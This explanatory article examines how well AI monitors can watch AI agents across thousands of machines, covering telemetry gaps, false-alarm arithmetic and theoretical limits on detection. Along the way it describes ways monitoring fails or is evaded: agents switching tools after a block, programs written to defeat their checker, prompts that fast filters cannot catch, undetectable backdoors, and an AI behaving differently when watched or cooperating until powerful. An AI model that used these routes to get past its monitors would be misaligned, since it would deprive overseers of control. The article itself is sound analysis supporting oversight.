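# How well AI can monitor other AI across thousands of computers

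## What a monitor sees and how its errors are counted

In computer security, a monitor is a program that examines activity on computers and raises an alarm when it finds signs of harm. Organisations have long used monitors called intrusion detection systems to catch human intruders. Many programs now running on company computers are AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools over many steps. An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, is hijacked by an outsider, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Agents also work faster than a person can follow, so companies and AI developers increasingly use other AI models to monitor them.

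An organisation might run AI agents on 10,000 machines and use a second AI, the monitor, to detect any agent that does something it should not. The machines are the monitor's fleet, and each agent it examines is a watched system. A watched system that acts to avoid setting off an alarm is an evader. Whether the monitor can do its job depends first on the records it receives, how often it misses misbehaviour, and how often it raises false alarms.

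### Telemetry and transcripts

Telemetry is the stream of short records that machines send to the monitor when, for example, a user logs in, a program starts or one computer contacts another. One example is Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2015 data set, *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*. A typical line holds a time, an account, a computer, a code for a program and the word "Start", but not the reason the program started. Over 58 days the laboratory collected 1.65 billion records from a network of 17,684 computers, or about 1,600 per computer per day. At that rate, 10,000 machines would send their monitor about 16 million records a day.

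A transcript is the record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. It holds much more about what the agent was trying to do, but a company that buys its agents from a vendor may receive only part of it. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes an event stream that customers can switch on. Events identify the user and the session, and record whether each tool call went ahead and what approved it. By default, the stream includes the length of prompts and replies but not their text, and it omits the arguments of tool calls, which include the commands themselves. Customers can choose to include the text and arguments, but the software always redacts the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Customers have to use their own systems to spot anomalies and raise alerts.

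Coverage is the share of machines and activity that the monitor can see. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examined where AI agents leave traces on Windows computers and found gaps at every vantage point. Network records show a connection to an AI service but not the program that opened it, and they miss models that run locally and laptops away from the company network. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss home-made scripts. Periodic scans miss most programs that run for a few seconds. Sensors on a laptop can't see inside virtual machines or detect agents that run in the cloud. On the test machine, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers examined, from its install path to its project history, while a short Python agent left evidence in two, as a connection to an AI provider and a command shell.

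Some gaps are more organisational than technical. Participants in workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, complained that logs were scattered across distributed systems and that staff used AI on personal devices (NIST, 2026).

### From records to alarms

The simplest way to turn records into alarms is to compare each record with a list of known signs of attack, such as a file name that earlier malware used. Scarfone and Mell (2007) call this signature-based detection in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. It works very well on known threats but largely fails on new ones. It also misses a multi-step attack if no single step clearly indicates an attack.

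Anomaly-based detection instead compares activity with a profile of what is normal. The software builds this profile by observing a network for days or weeks, then raises an alarm when activity departs from it. For example, if web traffic usually takes 13% of the bandwidth, the software would flag a day on which it takes far more. This method can catch threats that nobody has seen before, but it also produces many false alarms. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a large monthly file transfer for maintenance, which looks like an attack if it did not occur while the software was learning. Harmful activity that does occur during the learning period becomes part of the normal profile, so the software can miss it later.

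AI agents cause problems for both methods because their ordinary work resembles an intruder's. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week in June 2026 in which coding agents set off rules that the security company had written for human attackers. One agent tried to download a Python installer from the official website. A rule blocked the download, and when the agent switched to another tool, a second rule blocked that too. Switching methods after a failure used to be a good sign of a live attacker. Sophos reports that rules against access to stored credentials accounted for 56% of the blocks, counted by machine. It does not report how many harmless runs passed without a block, so readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate from its figures.

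Canale and Soulis formalise a related problem by separating a running program's behaviour (the processes it starts, the number and timing of its connections) from its identity (the software itself and the services it contacts). Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but differ in identity, such as an AI agent and an ordinary script that runs the same commands while connected to a different service. A detector that reads only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial and concede that real agents and scripts may differ in finer behaviour, such as the rhythm of a model's replies. They consider only whether an agent is present, but the same reasoning applies to harm. If a harmful run and a harmless run leave identical records, no monitor that works from those records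 can distinguish them.

The newest method is to have a language model read the transcript and judge it. A model can follow the agent's actions over many steps and compare them with what the user asked for, but it is slow. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) puts a language model at one to six seconds per answer and a simple statistical detector at 238,000 events a second on one processor core. At one record per answer, a single copy of the model would get through at most 86,400 records a day, about half of one per cent of the 16 million from the imagined fleet. More copies and larger batches help, but they cost more. The usual solution is to have faster detectors choose what the model reads, which means the model misses whatever they drop.

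### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 agent runs a suspicion score and raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. 100 of the runs are harmful and 900 are harmless. The table gives invented but plausible results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful runs with an alarm (of 100) | Harmless runs with an alarm (of 900) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
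|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 9 | 40% | 1% | 82% |
| Middle | 65 | 45 | 65% | 5% | 59% |
| Loose | 80 | 180 | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful cases. The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. In the middle row, the false alarm rate is only 5%, yet 45 of the 110 alarms (41%) are false because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones. Precision therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. The base rate here is a generous 10%, and precision drops sharply when harmful cases are rare.

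Moving the threshold from strict to loose catches 40 more harmful runs and adds 171 false alarms. Loosening the threshold to catch more harmful runs always risks more false alarms. Scarfone and Mell note that many organisations choose to miss less and accept spending more time sorting alarms. Lowering both the miss rate and the false alarm rate requires a better monitor or better records.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.85.

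AUROC includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as those at which half of all harmless runs raise an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with a high AUROC, 0.94, that caught only 38% of the cases it should have caught at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and 67% at one set for 10%. (The false alarm rates in the test were lower, at 0.3% and 5%.) A monitor with a higher AUROC can also be less useful than one with a lower AUROC. In another experiment, the researchers trained a monitor specifically for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. They had already looked at the test results by then, and a similar attempt at a stricter limit made detection much worse, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of training works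 reliably.

A reported rate also depends on what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole run. Suppose a monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 87% of harmless 200-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Monitors that are language models can give different verdicts on the same case. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times over 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in every trial, flagged 8 in every trial, and flagged 12 in only some trials. Running the monitor again would help with those 12 but, on this evidence, would do little for the 20 it always missed.

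### Three settings

A company defending its own computers can install sensors on them, decide which programs may run, and disconnect a machine that misbehaves. It usually did not build the agents and sees little of their reasoning. It can monitor only the devices it has enrolled, and its tools may miss some agents on those devices. Microsoft's Defender, for example, finds only AI agents that are on a list of supported products.

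An AI developer watching its own agents is in a much better position because it has whole transcripts, can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, and can halt the agent. Axios reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

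In a worldwide search for hostile AI, no single party owns the machines or receives their telemetry. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and according to NIST's report, there may be no central body to monitor how such models are used. One workshop participant called them "impossible to retract". Searchers would work mostly from outside, without transcripts or a known base rate, and would need other people's consent to switch anything off. An 80% detection rate on a developer's own transcripts is therefore very weak evidence of how well such a search would work.

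### Four ways to fail

Even a very capable monitor can fail if the evidence never reaches it. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, warns that if a company restricts outgoing traffic and forgets to approve the address of its own log collector, the telemetry disappears without an error message. At the collector, this can look the same as a day with little activity.

A monitor can also have the evidence and raise no alarm. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this failure from missing coverage. It reconstructs 56 attacks within 16.4 million log records and specifies in advance which records would prove each of the attacker's actions. The share of actions proved is the product of the success rates at three steps: the logs hold enough evidence, the investigator retrieves it, and the final report cites it. Each rate counts only the actions that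 passed the previous step. Eleven language models were tested, mainly on ten of the attacks. Of the actions that the logs could prove, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% on average, and their reports cited enough for 25.0%. The models were also given three leads, one of them genuine, which a monitor would not have.

Sometimes the alarm sounds and nobody acts on it. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the results of mock intrusions at two operators of critical infrastructure. One security team stopped the intrusion within minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), while the other received alerts and largely let the attack continue. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that one organisation did not know of the compromise until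 CISA told it. He describes that breach as undetected, which is true of the people and, on eWeek's account, false of the software. (The testers gained full control of both networks, including the one with the quick team.)

One likely reason alarms are neglected is that there are so many. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation gets roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest close to 1,000, though counts vary enormously. If each of the 10,000 machines completed one harmless agent run a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would add 100 alerts a day. Some organisations have also never decided how to respond to an alarm. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly turned up.

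Finally, the alarm can come too late. Security teams call the time between an intrusion and its discovery the dwell time, and CISA runs long, unannounced tests partly to measure it. With AI agents, much shorter delays matter. In the Sophos log, the coding agent tried again one second after a download was blocked. The detector that Canale and Soulis built scans once an hour, so many agent runs can start and finish unseen between scans. OpenAI's rule gives staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, and the agent may still be running during that time.

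## What computability theory rules out

Better sensors, better models and quicker staff would reduce all of these failures, but no engineering can remove some limits set by computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer at all. The theorems are sound, but they concern a monitor that is right about every possible program, and a company with 10,000 machines usually doesn't need one. They therefore don't prove that monitoring AI cannot work, although people often cite them as proof.

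### Cohen's virus and Rice's theorem

A computer virus is a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. The computer scientist Fred Cohen argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987), that nobody can write a detector that reads the code of any program and always determines correctly whether the program is a virus.

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It is itself a program, so a programmer can put a copy of it inside another program.
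2. The programmer writes a new program that begins by running the detector on the new program's own code. If the verdict is "virus", the program stops. If the verdict is "not a virus", it infects another file.
3. If the detector returns "virus", the program never infects anything, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong.
4. If the detector returns "not a virus", the program infects a file, so it is a virus and the detector is wrong again.

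Improving the detector doesn't help, because a programmer can build the same kind of counterexample from the improved version.

Alan Turing had used similar reasoning in the 1930s to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call such questions undecidable. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, a simple search can find out whether a program's code contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can always determine whether a program will ever delete a file.

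*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof. Applied to the example, it takes any program X and builds a second program that simulates X, then deletes a file only if X stops. Anyone who could always predict whether the second program deletes a file could also always predict whether X stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's original theorem covered the results programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves the same for the actions programs perform, which matter more to a monitor.

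People wrote antivirus software despite these results. Cohen noted that a scheme can be built to catch any particular virus, although some other virus can get past it. He suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses in exchange for catching a large number of viruses. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and then discuss what analysts can do in practice.

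### From viruses to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to superintelligent AI. They imagine a checker that determines whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary second program and then carries out a harmful operation. The harm occurs only if the second program stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can always allow harmless behaviour and block harmful behaviour.

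The result drew a lot of press attention, under headlines such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's practical conclusion is much milder. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which would allow for a monitor that erred once in a billion cases. Even this goes slightly beyond the proof, which shows only that every checker is wrong about some program, which may never turn up. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), pointed out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident for practical purposes. It left open whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

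Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers deal with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. They gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, whose behavior anyone can predict. They added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

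That last proposal would make today's agents much less useful. Coding agents write and run new programs, usually in general-purpose languages such as Python, and *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that these languages can express any computation. Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar point earlier, that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. CSER also argues that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. If so, such programs are unlikely to arise by accident, but an agent trying to evade monitoring might write one on purpose.

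Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that nobody can monitor advanced AI. But his definition of monitoring requires accurate predictions, in advance and for any input, of the advanced capabilities a system might show. A monitor doesn't need such predictions to raise an alarm when an agent starts copying a customer database.

Most of Yampolskiy's reasons are not theorems. He argues that people react too slowly, that large models acquire skills nobody tested for, that a system may behave differently when it recognises that someone is observing it, and that an AI may cooperate until it is powerful enough to turn on its operators. These are serious difficulties, but it would take experiments to find out how often they defeat a monitor. One of his arguments is close to circular, because he writes that emergent properties "by definition" cannot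 be detected in advance. That does not establish how many dangerous capabilities are emergent in this sense. He also argues that the only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. This is a good argument against predicting what a system will do, but a much weaker one against watching it as it runs. Yampolskiy himself recommends several kinds of monitoring, including full logs of an AI's history and AI systems that check each other.

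### Real machines are finite

The proofs of Turing and Rice assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so a self-contained program that runs for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, a checker can run the program for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps to find out whether it will ever do anything forbidden.

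But that can take a very long time. A program that uses 300 bits of memory, enough for about 38 characters of text, has around 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some programs with *m* bits of memory. Such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

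Time limits make the problem easier. If every program must finish within an hour, a checker can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program similar to Cohen's virus, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the checker reaches a verdict well before the time limit, the program has time to do the opposite, so the verdict is wrong.

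Checking every program on the imagined fleet this way would take roughly a second fleet of computers, and each program would start an hour late. The sandbox would also have to imitate the company's network and the internet well enough for the program to behave as it would outside.

Most programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test usually gave the right answer, but programs built to contradict their checker defeated every faster checker. Agents don't write random programs, so the simulations don't provide an error rate for a real monitor. They suggest the theorem matters mainly when a person or an AI is trying to exploit it.

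### Refusing whatever the monitor cannot verify

A monitor can block everything harmful by blocking whatever it cannot prove safe. Amer and colleagues study the effect of this on a guard, a program that reads a model's output and decides whether to pass it on. They show that if the model can produce any text and the rule for which outputs are forbidden is undecidable, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that uses randomness will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

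Wrongly blocking infinitely many outputs may do little harm, because nearly all of them might be texts that no one would ever want. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of ordinary outputs. Such a guard keeps a long list of common outputs known to be harmless and blocks everything else. However, no single algorithm can compile these lists for every set of outputs, and a useful list would be enormous because agents rarely write exactly the same program twice.

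If the monitor lets some harmful outputs through, a low average error offers little protection against an adversary. According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least the chance that an adversary is involved, times the chance that the adversary succeeds, times the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 involves an adversary, half of these adversaries succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 a run, or $500,000 a day for a fleet with 10,000 runs a day, however well the monitor handles everything else.

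Pérez-Acle describes a program that a strict monitor would have to refuse. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, which was still unknown when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

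A company loses nothing by refusing this program, since nobody needs it. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests a more modest goal. A company would specify what its agents must be able to do, and the monitor would approve a set of programs that covers all of that work and contains nothing forbidden. The monitor could approve or refuse any program that is neither needed nor forbidden. This works if such a set exists and can be checked. One probably exists for an agent that fills in forms with a few approved tools, but it is much harder to find one for an agent that writes new software.

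Strict rules can also block more harmless activity over time. Cohen considered stopping viruses from spreading by restricting how information passes between users. Tracking that flow exactly takes too much computation, so practical systems estimate it cautiously, and each estimate blocks some harmless sharing. He argued that such systems become less and less usable and drift towards complete isolation. A company whose monitor keeps refusing harmless work would face a similar loss of usability, and might loosen the rules or switch the monitor off.

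### Watching instead of predicting

A monitor that can intercept each action just before it takes effect does not have to predict what a program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can work perfectly if someone has listed the harmful actions in advance and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. The monitor compares each requested action with the list and halts the program if there is a match.

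This weakens the argument from superintelligence considerably. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harm comes from a single explicit operation. A monitor that intercepted that operation would block it every time without solving the halting problem. Two papers from 2026 omit this possibility. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm, partly because it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm. *The Two Boundaries* argues that no runtime monitor can determine, for arbitrary programs, whether the next action will break a rule. Both claims hold for a monitor that has to work out consequences or predict the next action, but not for one that only has to recognise a listed action when a program requests it.

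The three conditions are hard to meet. Canale and Soulis found gaps in coverage at every vantage point they examined, and a monitor cannot stop actions outside its coverage. Interception also slows the agent. If a language model takes one to six seconds to judge each action, a 200-step run takes about 3 to 20 minutes longer.

The list of harmful actions is the biggest problem. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but the harm may lie entirely in its contents. Amer and colleagues show that perfect monitoring is again impossible if the monitor must judge the content before delivery and the rule about content is undecidable. Cohen gave a similar example in the 1980s. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can compile a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus under his definition. Whether a particular use of the compiler is malicious depends on the source code, so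 a monitor still has to judge that code. Cohen concluded that perfect detection by behaviour is impossible too, but his example supports this only where the harm depends on content.

Some rules are difficult to check even with unlimited time to watch. Pérez-Acle compares three:

| Rule | Can watching prove a violation? | Can any checkable evidence clear every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
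| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer each request eventually | No | No |

To test the rule about secrets, a checker can run the program twice with different secrets and compare what it publishes. If only one run has published something, the other may have finished, which would mean a leak, or it may just be slow. Similarly, a program that has not yet answered a request may still answer it later. Deadlines solve both problems, because a checker can easily tell whether an answer arrived within an hour. But a deadline changes the rule, and a program can comply for an hour and then leak the secret.

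### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The halting problem is much less of an obstacle when programs have a time limit, but some impossibility results hold even for programs that must finish quickly. These results come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read a language model's prompts or answers and reject those that seem harmful.

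Their main theorem concerns prompts and makes four assumptions. First, the filter runs much faster than the model. Second, the filter's developers can send the model test prompts, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when it is in use. Third, there are many different ordinary prompts, and the filter must accept them. Fourth, "time-lock puzzles" exist. These are problems that nobody can solve in much less than a set amount of computing time, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, though their difficulty rests on unproved assumptions.

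Under these conditions, an adversary can, for some models, easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from ordinary ones. If the model cooperates with the adversary, even a filter with much more computing time fails, and the proof relies on weaker cryptographic assumptions.

Filters on answers face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is another that runs at a similar speed and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes that the filter cannot consult the standard that defines harm. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise from the answer. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

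Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is more than they prove. Their theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, not that any model now in use does, and they concede that the model in their proof may be contrived. They reply that flaws in computer security have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that took more than $60 million. The example shows that attackers can exploit a flaw that seems contrived, but not how often this happens.

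The assumption about speed, at least, is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) observes that real filters must decide quickly and with little compute, while the model may reason at length. This gap is likely to be widest in a large fleet, where detectors that use little compute have to do most of the sorting. Only experiments can show how much detection suffers in practice when the monitor is weaker than the system it watches.

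A company could instead use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then need a way to trust the filter, and that if it had one, it might as well use the filter for the work. The objection is weaker if the filter is trustworthy but too expensive to do all the work, since the company could save it for the riskiest actions.

The theorem about fast filters limits AI developers less than customers, because developers can examine a model's internals and customers usually cannot. But internal access does not guarantee detection. According to Yampolskiy, Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the classifier's code. This result concerns deliberate sabotage during training, so it is most relevant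 to companies that run models from developers they do not trust.

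## How accurate a monitor of thousands of machines must be

None of these theorems rules out a monitor that makes occasional mistakes. How many mistakes a company can tolerate depends largely on how rare harm is, since precision falls as harmful sessions become rarer.

Suppose each of the fleet's 10,000 machines hosts 100 agent sessions (single runs of an agent) a day, for a total of one million. Suppose also that 10 of those sessions are harmful. This figure is invented, and a real company would not know how many of its sessions were harmful.

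### From error rates to precision

If 10 of one million sessions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless sessions. Its precision is therefore about 0.09%, meaning that about one in 1,100 alarms is genuine.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the general formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Harmful sessions that raise an alarm make up *b* × *d* of all sessions, and harmless sessions that raise one make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the harmful part divided by the total:

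precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alarm is genuine are the odds of harm before the alarm, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by *d*/*f*. Here *d*/*f* is 90, so an alarm is strong evidence of harm, but it raises the odds only from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and lowers the false alarm rate.

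| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Genuine alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 91 in a million | 91 | 9 | 9% |
| 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 9 | 90% |

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor can raise only 9 false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million. A team that can check 100 alarms a day can tolerate a rate ten times as high, about 91 in a million, if it accepts that 10 of every 11 alarms will be false.

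Improving the detection rate barely helps. At a 1% false alarm rate, catching all 10 harmful sessions instead of nine would add one genuine alarm a day to the 10,000 false ones. The share of sessions that are harmful matters much more. If 1,000 sessions a day were harmful instead of 10, and the monitor caught 90% of them, about 8% of its alarms would be genuine. If only one were harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million for half of the alarms to be genuine.

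### Axelsson's one in 100,000

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and ignoring how rare the event being tested for is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, producing about a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and a single security officer who probably had other duties.

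Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site has one false alarm a day. If the monitor also catches both intrusions, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are genuine. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two genuine ones, so only about 2% of alarms are genuine. The imagined fleet has half of Axelsson's base rate. With 90% detection, it would need a false alarm rate of about 4.5 in a million for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

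Axelsson's standard depends on the judgement that an officer who keeps finding false alarms will start to ignore all of them. Axelsson conceded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version published in 2000, that nobody had tested this in computer security. He relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

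Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more closely related experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the commands that a coding agent wanted to run. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting a monitor meant to replace these approval requests. Still, Axelsson would have predicted the decline within sessions.

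Axelsson also compared his standard with published tests of detectors. In 1999 he doubted that even detectors with fixed rules could meet it. By 2000 he had found a few that came close. The anomaly detectors he compared that learned statistical profiles of normal behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. He concluded that proving either that detectors could meet the standard or that they could not would take a lot more work.

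### Low false alarm rates are hard to reach and hard to prove

Most tests of monitors for AI agents include a far higher share of harmful cases than a company would see. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the several detectors they then tested had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every genuine one. On the imagined fleet, it would raise about 192,000 false alarms a day while catching seven or eight harmful sessions.

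The best result in the same study from a monitor not trained on the test data is also far from the target. That result came from AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones on one benchmark. At that rate, it would raise about 38,000 false alarms a day on the fleet.

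A false alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs the testers include. The detector that flagged 19% of harmless runs overall flagged 12% of ordinary ones and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be between 3.9% and 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless runs. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual but legitimate work can expect precision near the lower end.

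Some researchers start from how many alarms people can review. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report the detection rate at a fixed limit on false alarms rather than using measures that change with the share of harmful cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alarms a team can handle. This approach is sensible, but the limits in current research are very loose for a large fleet. Pramod and colleagues allow a false alarm rate of up to 10%, which would be 100,000 false alarms a day. Tightening the threshold to 91 in a million would also lower the detection rate, possibly to almost nothing, so the table's 90% detection rate is generous.

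Proving that a monitor is accurate enough takes a lot of data. A monitor with a false alarm rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup> chance of raising no false alarms in *m* independent harmless cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this to calculate the fewest harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below a given limit. A 5% limit needs at least 59 cases. By the same formula, a limit of 9 in a million needs about 333,000. The fleet produces that many sessions in eight hours, but the developer must know that they are harmless, and sessions that repeat the same task are not independent.

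If the monitor judges individual steps, the limit on false alarms per step can be much stricter. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that the false alarm rate for a whole task is between the rate for one step and that rate times the number of steps. In a session of 200 steps, a limit of 9 in a million per session could therefore require a rate per step as low as 4.5 in 100 million. If false alarms always came together in the same few sessions, 9 in a million per step would be enough.

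Real errors fall between these extremes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a detector on an agent being pressed by another agent to reveal a secret. The detector read the first agent's internal activity before each reply and had a 5% false alarm rate per reply. With a typical 23 replies per episode, independent errors would cause at least one false alarm in 69% of the episodes in which the agent never gave in. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to occur in the same episodes.

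### Adding a second monitor

Suppose the company adds a second monitor with the same error rates and investigates a session only if both monitors flag it. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one monitor doesn't change the chance that the other makes the same mistake. Together they flag 81% of harmful sessions (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01% of harmless ones (0.01 × 0.01). The team gets about 8 genuine alarms and 100 false ones a day, so precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%. Requiring a third independent monitor to agree would reduce this to about seven genuine alarms and one false one a day, but detection would fall to 73%.

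But if both monitors make the same errors, the second adds nothing, and the team still gets about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even a little overlap removes most of the gain. If the second monitor repeats one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms, instead of the one in a hundred that independence implies, the team gets 1,000 false alarms a day and precision is about 0.8%. Two language models that read the same transcript may well both wrongly flag the same odd but harmless command, and experiments are needed to measure how often AI models share errors.

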